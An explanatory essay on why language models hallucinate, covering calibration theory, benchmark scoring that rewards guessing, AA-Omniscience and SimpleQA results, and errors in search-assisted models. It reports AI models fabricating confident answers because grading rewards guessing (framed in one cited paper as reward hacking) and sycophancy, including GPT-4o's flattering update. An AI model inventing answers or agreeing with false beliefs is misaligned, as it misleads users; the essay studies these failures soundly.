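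That is half the slope the theorem gives with δ at zero, but miscalibration also rose, and the theorem subtracts it. The result is therefore consistent with the bound but does not confirm its exact size. Miao and Kearns warn that the coefficients vary considerably between kinds of model and data, and they claim only the general relationship.

Their other experiment is a better test of the role of calibration. They repeated a small part of the training data, as little as 5%, to make the model overconfident about those facts without changing the singleton rate. Hallucination fell by up to 40%, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations, as you would expect if there is a trade-off between calibration and avoiding errors. They also found the link with singletons when they trained language models further on short biographies. The journal's reviewers were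 Kalai and Vempala, who devised the theory, so this isn't a fully independent check.

### Errors that singletons don't explain

Models are known for inventing references to books and articles, and the singleton rate can't easily explain this. Authors publicise their work, so the same reference tends to appear on personal pages, in CVs and in other people's bibliographies. Kalai and colleagues raise this difficulty themselves and suggest that models invent references because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

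"Why Language Models Hallucinate" treats this as an example of a second cause of error, the *poor model*. Either the type of model can't represent something, or it can but the particular model fits badly. The theorem covers both cases, because a model that represents something badly will also do badly on the Is-It-Valid test.

One example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". The model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it can't tell them apart and must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. DeepSeek-V3's failure to count letters has a similar cause.

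The explanation for references is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues don't test it. It also makes the theory hard to refute, since errors on rare facts can be attributed to singletons and errors on common facts to a poor model. For practical purposes, an invented reference is still a knowledge-gap error, because the model never learned the reference reliably, even though the text was available in training.

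The 2025 preprint lists other causes more briefly. Some problems, such as breaking a good cipher, need more computation than any model has. Other questions are unlike the training text. A model that has seen few questions like "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may answer incorrectly.

The last cause is errors in the training data. Kalai and colleagues prove their theorems only for error-free data, and say just that more model errors may be expected when the data contain some. Their theory therefore explains why a model invents a birthday but gives no precise account of imitative falsehoods, even though these also come from fitting the training text.

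### Is guessing a failure to learn?

The training objective is part of the reason a model invents a birthday, even though the error looks like a clear case of not having learned enough under Lin and colleagues' division of causes.

Pre-training text may include a biography that gives the birthday of someone the model has never read about. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates, its loss on that date is −ln(1/365), or about 5.9. If it instead puts 90% of its probability on saying it doesn't know and spreads the other 10% evenly over the dates, its loss is about 8.2. Biographies don't usually say that the writer doesn't know the subject's birthday, so pre-training favours guessing.

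The training objective therefore partly causes knowledge-gap errors, as it does imitative falsehoods, even though the invented date may not appear in any text.

The division would hold even for a model that matched its training text perfectly. Such a model would still repeat misconceptions as often as people write them, but it would stop inventing birthdays, because it would have learned every one that the text could contain. Kalai and colleagues note that this would take a prohibitive amount of training data. More data and larger models fill some gaps, but they don't remove the pressure to guess about what is still missing.

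### Why post-training doesn't stop the guessing

Post-training could in principle remove these errors, because a developer can move probability from invented dates to "I don't know". This makes δ large, so the theorem no longer applies. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They give the example of a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and declines to answer any other question.

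That system would be very limited. The preprint also cites theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. So models can avoid hallucinating, but avoiding it completely may make them much less useful.

Post-training can make a model's calibration worse. The preprint reprints OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4. Before *reinforcement learning* (training by reward), the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so its confidence in an option closely matched how often that option was right. After reinforcement learning, the match was worse. In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala blamed this on post-training that penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

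The GPT-4 results can't establish that, because they cover one old model and the possible answers were A, B, C and D, with no way to abstain. Losing calibration isn't always bad, either. A model that declines whenever it would have guessed has a large δ but makes fewer errors. Users need a model to answer when it is likely to be right and abstain when it isn't, which Kalai and colleagues call *behavioural calibration*.

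One explanation for why models keep guessing is the way people grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. Even guessing a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than saying "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards in mid-2025, including tests of mathematics, science and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Even on WildBench, then, a model may score higher by making something up than by saying it doesn't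 know.

One of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Calibration doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence in each answer would get a perfect score.

These benchmarks can affect a model even if its developer doesn't train on them. Developers use the scores to choose between training data, algorithms and versions of a model, and a version that abstains more often will tend to look worse. *Reward models*, which score answers during post-training, may also encourage guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), if they score long, confident answers above accurate ones, the language model will learn to produce detailed fabrications.

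This account is reasonable, but Kalai and colleagues don't show how much of the guessing it explains. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that they name both a lack of knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes, but don't separate the two in an experiment. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models under different grading rules and compare how many answers they invent.

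### When is an answer worth the risk?

A grader can discourage guessing by taking points off for wrong answers. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with probability p of being right expects to earn:

p − (1 − p)·L

This is more than 0 when p is greater than L/(1 + L). Call that value t, the confidence threshold. Solving for L gives the penalty that goes with any chosen threshold:

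L = t/(1 − t)

If a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident, the scoring must deduct 1 point for a wrong answer. For a threshold of 90%, it must deduct 9 points. The 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but this is a misprint. The correct penalty is 3 (0.75/0.25), as in the journal version, and a penalty of 2 would set the threshold at 67%.

Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75% confident.

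OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much the penalty matters. In OpenAI's post about the preprint, Kalai and colleagues compared gpt-5-thinking-mini, a small model in the GPT-5 family, with the older o4-mini:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins by two points, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Applying the formula to these figures gives the following scores per 100 questions:

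| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | 50% | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | 75% | −56 | −201 |
| 9 | 90% | −212 | −651 |

The ranking reverses at a penalty of only about 0.04 (a threshold of 4%), so almost anyone who minds being misled at all should prefer the newer model. But it still answers too often. Only 46% of its answers were right, and with a penalty of 1 or more it would have scored higher by declining every question.

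Kalai and colleagues later ran both models again. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. When the researchers then told the models to make their best guess because only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its right answers rose to 21.8%, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction, and its wrong answers rose to 76.7%.

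The two models seem to have about the same amount of knowledge, so most of the difference in their error rates comes from how often they guess. The newer model was largely justified in not answering. When the instruction led it to answer about another 62% of the questions, its share of right answers rose by less than 6 percentage points, so fewer than one in ten of those extra answers was right.

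The comparison also counts against the theory in one respect. OpenAI released a model that gave slightly fewer correct answers than its predecessor on this test but far fewer wrong ones, so the pressure to score well on accuracy evidently didn't stop the company from releasing a model that guesses less. Kalai and colleagues themselves say that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, so grading that rewards guessing may slow progress but hasn't prevented it.

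### Would different grading help?

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an *open rubric*, in the main benchmarks as well as in special tests for hallucination. Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, but graders have usually applied them without telling the model. If the rule is visible, a good model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do in exams. If the rule is hidden, the developer has to choose one level of caution for every test.

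They tried this with four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered the SimpleQA questions twice, then compared its two answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. With no scoring rule in the question, this check reduced both wrong and right answers. The share of wrong answers below follows from the published scores:

| | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
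|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two-thirds but would have lowered the model's rank on an accuracy leaderboard. When the questions included the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero.

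The improvement at zero penalty is less impressive than it sounds because it came from a different procedure. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. This is a sensible use of the extra computation, but it means that the method that scored better under an open rubric isn't quite the one that scored worse under accuracy.

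Stating the rule helped even without the check. With a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5's average score per question rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with instructions equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing. These models were either poor at judging their own chances or poor at acting on that judgement. Better grading gives developers a reason to fix this, but not a method. Some training methods reward abstention directly.

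Even a very accurate model gains by guessing when it can't find an answer, if the grading gives no credit for admitting this. According to OpenAI's post, some models get nearly 100% on simple tests like SimpleQA, but some questions have no answer that a model could find, such as a birthday that nobody has listed. A model with a search engine has the same incentive to guess when its search finds nothing.

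A model also doesn't have to be large to abstain when it can't answer reliably. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has some must estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. This is a fair point about what is possible, but it doesn't show that small models abstain well in practice.

Another objection is that a benchmark may not need penalties, because a test can report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, as SimpleQA already does. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, an ideal model answers as many questions correctly as possible while keeping wrong answers to a minimum. People still quoted SimpleQA's accuracy figure, and Kalai and colleagues give Google's launch of Gemini 3 as an example. This supports their view that the headline score has to change, though it also suggests that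 leaderboards could ignore an open rubric just as easily.

Sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude. A biography with one wrong date counts as an error, as does one that is wrong throughout. A model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant, and these responses don't fit the categories well. Stating exact probabilities isn't always a natural alternative, because few people want to hear that a model is 1/365 certain of a birthday.

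The most serious limitation is that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could do very well on tests that state the penalty and still guess freely in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that tests with hidden but suitable penalties could measure whether a model can infer how serious an error would be. An invented meaning for an acronym is less serious than an invented weight limit for a lift. With open rubrics, test designers don't have to agree on how serious each error is, because even an arbitrary threshold is fair if the question states it. In ordinary use, someone still has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

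## Which errors dominate in models that answer from memory?

Knowledge-gap errors are the main problem for most models that answer from memory. Larger models have fewer gaps, but size is a poor guide to how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the answer. As of late 2026, one leading model guesses wrongly, instead of declining to answer, on most of the questions it doesn't get right, while another almost never does. Other errors matter more in some kinds of model. Base models repeat misconceptions more readily, models that answer directly are more prone to mistakes in working out the answer, and training on human approval can make a model agree with a user who is wrong.

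### A test that penalises guessing

Much of the recent evidence comes from AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025), a benchmark that the testing company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated system running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out the ambiguous and easy ones. The models answer without search or documents, with instructions to be clear when they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. They therefore get more encouragement to abstain than an ordinary user gives them.

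Another model then grades each answer as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). The two main measures are:

Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index deducts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 models when the index launched.

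The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that weren't correct. People often mistake it for the share of all questions that a model gets wrong. That share is the hallucination rate multiplied by the proportion of questions the model didn't answer correctly. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, so it answered 0.26 × 84%, or about 22%, of all questions wrongly. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly.

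The table applies the same calculation to three more models. The rate for Claude 4.1 Opus comes from the benchmark's launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Gemini 3 Pro joined the ranking shortly afterwards, and its figures come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, and the last one ignores partially correct answers.

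| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Chance that a definite answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 42% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 54% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 41% | 56% |

Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate, but its definite answers were no more likely to be right than GPT-5's. It gave fewer wrong answers because it answered less often. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest hallucination rate of the five models, but its answers were the most likely to be right because it had more of the facts in memory. Someone choosing between these models needs at least two of the columns. Under the scoring rule from the previous section, GPT-5 scores higher than Haiku if the threshold for answering is below about 45%, and Haiku scores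 higher above that.

These percentages are not everyday error rates, because the test only includes questions that were hard for current models. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources are from English-speaking countries. The grading is also strict in places. For example, the grader's instructions count "1.5" as incorrect when the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of a software library, though few people would call that a hallucination.

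The benchmark doesn't sort errors by cause, but most are probably knowledge gaps. In another grading example, the question is which county contained a farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case. The right answer is Faulkner County, and the sample wrong answer is Polk County. There is no popular belief about that farm for a model to copy, and the question takes very little reasoning.

### Knowing more and guessing less

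Scores have improved quickly. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index at launch, 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the same version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page.

In October 2026 the company replaced it with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it for that reason. As of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page gives these leaders:

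| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy (best setting of each model) | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% | – |
| Lowest hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Secondary reports disagree about the two Gemini models. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that rate for Carbon, but on the company's own page that figure, rounded, is Argon's. Voss also describes it as the rate "on factual questions", which encourages the common misreading that it is the share of all questions answered wrongly. If Argon gets about half the questions right, a 4% hallucination rate means it answers only about 2% of all questions wrongly.

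Carbon and Fable 5.1 both do well, but in different ways. Fable's accuracy of 68% and index of 46 imply that it answers 22% of the questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of about 69%. Carbon's index and rate imply that it gets about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Fable gets more questions right, but when it can't answer correctly, it usually gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Carbon is the better choice for anyone who wants a model to be at least 35% sure before it answers.

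Comparing Carbon with Gemini 3 Pro shows roughly how much abstention can reduce errors. Gemini 3 Pro answered about 41% of questions wrongly, and Carbon answered 5% wrongly. If Carbon had kept Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate of 88%, its extra knowledge would have lowered the share of wrong answers only to about 36%, so most of the improvement came from guessing less. The two models took different versions of the test, and the newer version is harder, so this comparison probably understates how much Carbon's knowledge improved, but that is unlikely to change the conclusion.

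A model's size mainly affects how much it knows. Among models with published parameter counts, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were clearly more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta, scored better on the index than larger models in the Kimi K2 family because its hallucination rate was only 51%. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, with 9 billion parameters, also beat models of its own size and larger. General ability did not reliably predict index scores either, since MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on broad tests but badly on the index.

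This is roughly what we would expect given the causes. More parameters let a model store more facts, but whether it guesses about facts it hasn't stored depends on what its developer rewarded.

There is little sign that developers have trained their models on the 10% of questions that are public. Across 86 models, the average index was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, according to Artificial Analysis.

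The test also partly achieves what Kalai and colleagues wanted, a penalty for guessing in the main rankings. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience now makes up 10% of the company's overall ranking of models, and the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. If a model answered half the questions correctly and declined the rest, one more guess would raise this part of its score only if the guess were more than 50% likely to be right.

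### Base models

A base model can be expected to make every kind of closed-book error. It hasn't been trained to answer "I don't know", so it fills gaps with plausible text. It also hasn't been trained to give the true answer rather than the popular one, and it doesn't normally write out its working unless the text it is continuing does.

Few direct measurements exist, because tests like AA-Omniscience rely on a model following instructions. On TruthfulQA, base models do worse than chat models with similar general knowledge, so imitative falsehoods are a bigger concern in this class than in any other. They still probably aren't the largest problem, because common misconceptions cover a limited number of subjects, while a model can lack knowledge of almost anything.

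One advantage of base models is that their probabilities tend to be well calibrated. A developer can use these probabilities to identify which facts the model hasn't learned, and then decide in post-training which questions the model shouldn't answer.

Anyone building on a base model should therefore first train it to abstain, then check it for misconceptions in the field where people will use it. This order is an inference from the causes of the errors, since nobody seems to have compared the two remedies on the same base model.

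### Small models

Small models store fewer facts, so they should have more gaps and more to gain from abstaining. Measurements from 2026 support this and show how much models of similar size can differ. The table uses the original version of AA-Omniscience. The figures come from Artificial Analysis (2026) on MiniCPM5-2B, a model from the Chinese group OpenBMB, and from Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026). Where Artificial Analysis gave only an index or a rate, the shares are calculated from it.

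| Model | Parameters | Right | Wrong | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.8 billion | Under 6% | At least 89% | −89 |
| MiniCPM5-1B | 1 billion | About 1% or less | About 1% | −1 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 2.6 billion | 8% | 20% | −12 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 billion | 16% | 69% | −53 |

The two smallest models have about the same number of parameters and answer almost none of these questions correctly, but one gives a wrong answer nearly every time while the other nearly always declines. This is good evidence for the claim by Kalai and colleagues that a model doesn't have to be large to abstain.

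Qwen3.5 9B gives twice as many right answers as MiniCPM5-2B, but more than three times as many wrong ones. It would be the better choice only for someone willing to accept answers with about a 14% chance of being right. Few people would want that, though it might suit someone looking for ideas to check.

MiniCPM5-1B also shows how a low hallucination rate can make a model look better than it is. Its 1% rate was the lowest on the September 2026 results page, far below that of any large model. A commenter on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, pointed out that a small model can get such a score by often refusing to answer, so the score needs to be read alongside the model's accuracy and how many questions it answers.

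It isn't clear what made this model so cautious. OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5 1B* page lists two sets of closed-book trivia questions among the model's reinforcement learning data. Training on trivia could teach a model to guess or to refuse, depending on whether a wrong answer scores lower than a refusal.

Processing errors are probably more common in small models too, but they are hard to separate from gaps in knowledge. The small models that Valjakka and colleagues tested were wrong on 72% of questions that combine several facts and about 30% of ordinary trivia questions. A model that gets each fact right 70% of the time will get two independent facts right 49% of the time, so missing knowledge alone could account for an error rate of 51%. The other 21 points could come from failures to combine the facts, or the facts in the harder questions may have been more obscure.

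For small models, abstention is by far the first problem to tackle. Training a small model to recall more facts is a poor use of its limited capacity when a search engine can supply them. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but good judgement about its limits are well suited to working with search. A model still has to know enough to search for the right thing. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP" (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that expands the abbreviation to "Multi Client Persistence" will look up the wrong subject.

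### Instruction-tuned models

Instruction-tuned models have been trained in ways that suppress famous myths, so their errors should be mostly knowledge gaps, with some processing errors because they answer without written working. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (the safety and testing document published with the model) gives SimpleQA results from August 2025 for two such models. GPT-4o got 44% of the questions right and 52% wrong, and its successor, gpt-5-main, got 46% right and 47% wrong. Both rarely declined to answer. Instruction-tuned models can abstain much more often than that, as Llama 3.1 405B did on AA-Omniscience, where its hallucination rate was 51%.

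Post-training can also teach a model to agree with a user's false beliefs, which pretraining does less to encourage. Researchers call this error *sycophancy*.

Suppose a user makes a false claim, and raters choose between a reply that corrects it and one that agrees with it. If 40% know the facts and choose the correction, while the other 60% can't tell which reply is right and choose the more agreeable one, a reward model fitted to these choices will score agreement higher. In the formula developers commonly use, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards agreeing. This flaw in the reward can go unnoticed because agreeing with users is also accurate when they are right.

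Those percentages are invented, but there is evidence for the mechanism. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that, in human preference data, matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. It also found that a user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer could lower accuracy by up to 27% in the models tested, which are now old.

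In a more recent example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had unintentionally made the model flatter users and endorse what they said. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company blamed a combination of changes that had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One of those changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

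Developers can reduce the problem when they train against it. On OpenAI's own test, where a lower score is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and gpt-5-main 0.052. That test covers agreeableness in general, so it measures agreement with false claims less directly than a test built around them. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) altered competition mathematics problems so that the statement to be proved was false. GPT-5, the best model tested, went along with the false statement 29% of the time. It is a reasoning model, so writing out the steps evidently doesn't prevent this kind of error.

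Sycophancy differs from a knowledge gap because the model may give the right answer when nobody has suggested a wrong one. Measuring it requires asking each question twice, once neutrally and once with the false belief attached, and counting only the questions the model gets right when asked neutrally. A test with only neutral questions, like AA-Omniscience, can't detect it.

Abstention is still the first thing to fix in an instruction-tuned model that answers neutral factual questions. Where users routinely state what they already believe, as when describing their symptoms or a legal dispute, the model's tendency to agree with false beliefs deserves equal priority. More training on user approval could make that tendency worse.

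### Reasoning models

Reasoning models should make far fewer processing errors. Each step a model writes becomes part of the text it works from, so the model can split a hard problem into easy ones. To multiply 1241 by 123, it can work out 1241 × 100 = 124,100, 1241 × 20 = 24,820 and 1241 × 3 = 3,723, then add them to get 152,643. GPT-3, which got this wrong, had to produce the whole answer at once.

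Reasoning can help a model infer a fact it can't recall, but only if it can recall related ones. For example, if it can recall that someone died in 1950 aged 72, it can work out that they were born in 1877 or 1878. Reasoning can also help a model detect its own uncertainty, such as when its attempts at an answer keep changing. But the model could instead use the extra steps to justify a guess.

OpenAI's results on PersonQA, its set of questions about public figures, caused some alarm in April 2025 because the newer reasoning models did worse than the older one. The first two columns come from the system card for o3 and o4-mini. The other columns are based on the assumption that both percentages are shares of all questions, as they are for SimpleQA.

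| Model | Right | Hallucinated | Neither | Chance that an answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% |

OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate. The numbers fit this. Per 100 questions, o3 gave 29 more answers than o1, 12 of them right and 17 wrong. The change is that o3 guesses more often, which doesn't suggest that it has less knowledge than o1. o4-mini is a smaller model, and its more limited knowledge was also part of the problem.

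These results don't show that reasoning itself causes hallucination, because the three models differed in much more than how they reasoned, and later results make that claim harder to defend. In the GPT-5 system card, gpt-5-thinking got 55% of SimpleQA questions right and 40% wrong, compared with 54% and 46% for o3. This small improvement came almost entirely from declining to answer more often. Wrong answers fell much further between the small models, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini.

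The same card reports that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 on open-ended prompts, with and without web access. The improvement may be so much larger than on SimpleQA because a model can leave uncertain details out of a long answer, whereas a SimpleQA question requires one particular detail.

Neither reasoning nor size determines whether a model guesses. As of November 2026, a reasoning model, Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting, had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. But Fable 5.1, also a reasoning model, had a rate of about 69% at its maximum setting.

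On SimpleQA, the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking got 9 percentage points more of the questions right than gpt-5-main and 7 points fewer wrong, though it was still wrong on 40% of them. This is the nearest thing to a direct comparison of recall with and without reasoning, but OpenAI presents the two as separate models, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with reasoning.

The first priority for a reasoning model is to reward it for declining to answer when its reasoning produces no good evidence for an answer. More training on mathematics and logic puzzles will make it better at problems it can work out, but there is no reason to expect this training to teach it when to stop guessing about facts.

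| Class | Errors the causes predict | What measurements show | What to fix first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Gaps, misconceptions and processing errors | More misconceptions than in chat models; little direct data on gaps | Teach abstention, then check for misconceptions in the intended field |
| Small | Mostly gaps, with more processing errors | From 1% to about 90% of hard questions answered wrongly, depending on willingness to guess | Abstention, with search to supply the facts |
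| Instruction-tuned | Gaps, some processing errors, agreement with users | About half of SimpleQA wrong in two 2025 models; sycophancy reduced by training | Abstention, and sycophancy where users state their beliefs |
| Reasoning | Mostly gaps | Hallucination rates from 4% to about 69% among leading models | Abstention when the working produces no evidence |

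## Which errors dominate in models that search, read documents or use tools?

Access to sources fills most of the gaps in a model's knowledge, and the errors that remain are more often unfaithful answers. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking got 55% of the questions right from memory, and *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% for the same model with web search. The paper also cites an error rate of about 3% in the benchmark itself, which leaves little room for improvement. Its own test is much harder and requires models to support their claims with references. Even the best search-assisted model failed that test about 30% of the time.

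There are several points at which a search-assisted model can go wrong:

| Step | What can go wrong | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search | The model answers from memory about something it never learned | Knowledge-gap error |
| Searching | No useful page turns up, and the model guesses | Knowledge-gap error |
| Choosing a page | The page is false, and the model repeats it | Falsehood copied from a source |
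| Reading | The model sees only part of the page and fills in the rest | Unfaithful answer |
| Writing the answer | The model adds or changes a detail | Unfaithful answer |

Google's FACTS benchmark tests models from memory, with search and with supplied documents. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these accuracy scores for three models from 2025:

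| Model | From memory | With search | With a supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |

The best and worst of these models were 46 points apart from memory, but only 11 points apart with search. Search evidently makes up for much of what a model doesn't know. With supplied documents, GPT-5 did slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro, although Gemini scored 21 points higher from memory. Three models are a small sample, but there is no sign here that a model with more knowledge is more faithful to a text.

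Each column uses different questions, so the table doesn't show exactly how much search improved any one model. A model answering from memory can also score low because it is cautious. Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer about a third of the SimpleQA questions in the tests by Kalai and colleagues.

### When the source is false

In May 2024, soon after Google began showing AI-written answers in its search results, one of them suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. Fortune (2024) traced the advice to an apparent joke posted on Reddit 11 years earlier. The Daily Dot's *Google's news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* noted that this wasn't a complete hallucination, because the answer came from a real, if dubious, source.

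The answer that recommended glue on pizza was faithful to the wording of its source but still false. It resembles an imitative falsehood, except that the false text reached the model through search instead of training. A single page can be enough to cause this error, because it may contain the only answer in the text the model retrieves. Search therefore lets in falsehoods that are much too rare for a model to pick up in training, such as the claim that glue belongs on pizza, which hardly anyone believes.

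A few weeks later, a follow-up in Fortune (2024) described an answer that recommended rocks as a source of minerals, apparently based on a satirical article in the Onion. A checker that only compared the answer with the page would probably pass it, though you could argue that presenting satire as health advice misreports the source, even if every word matches.

These anecdotes come from one product launch more than two years ago, so they don't show how often current systems make this mistake. They do show why a good faithfulness score isn't enough. Fan and colleagues check only whether the reference exists and whether it supports the claim, and a model that cites a false page and reports it accurately passes both checks.

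Training a model to abstain is unlikely to help much either, because the model has found an answer and has a source for it. A better remedy is to choose sources better, for example by giving forum posts less weight than reference works, or by requiring agreement between pages. Agreement is only useful if the pages are independent, since websites can copy false claims from each other.

### Invented references and real ones that don't support the claim

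HalluHard, the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, has 950 opening questions: 250 each in law, research and medicine, and 200 in programming. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers have more than 1,000 citations, and half have 5 to 30. Another language model reads the conversation and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model under test is instructed to cite a source for its factual claims.

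An automated judge extracts claims from the answers, searches for the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. A claim fails if its reference doesn't exist, has the wrong details or doesn't fully support it. Programming answers seldom cite anything, so the judge instead checks them for packages, functions and similar items that don't exist, and fails the whole answer if it finds one.

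The table gives the failure rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested with and without search. To limit the cost, they used 100 of the opening questions in each field except programming, and sampled up to five claims per answer.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
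| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search cut the average for Claude Opus 4.5 in half, mainly because of large improvements in research and medicine. In the other two fields, Claude improved at law but got slightly worse at programming, while search made GPT-5.2 much better at programming but no better at law.

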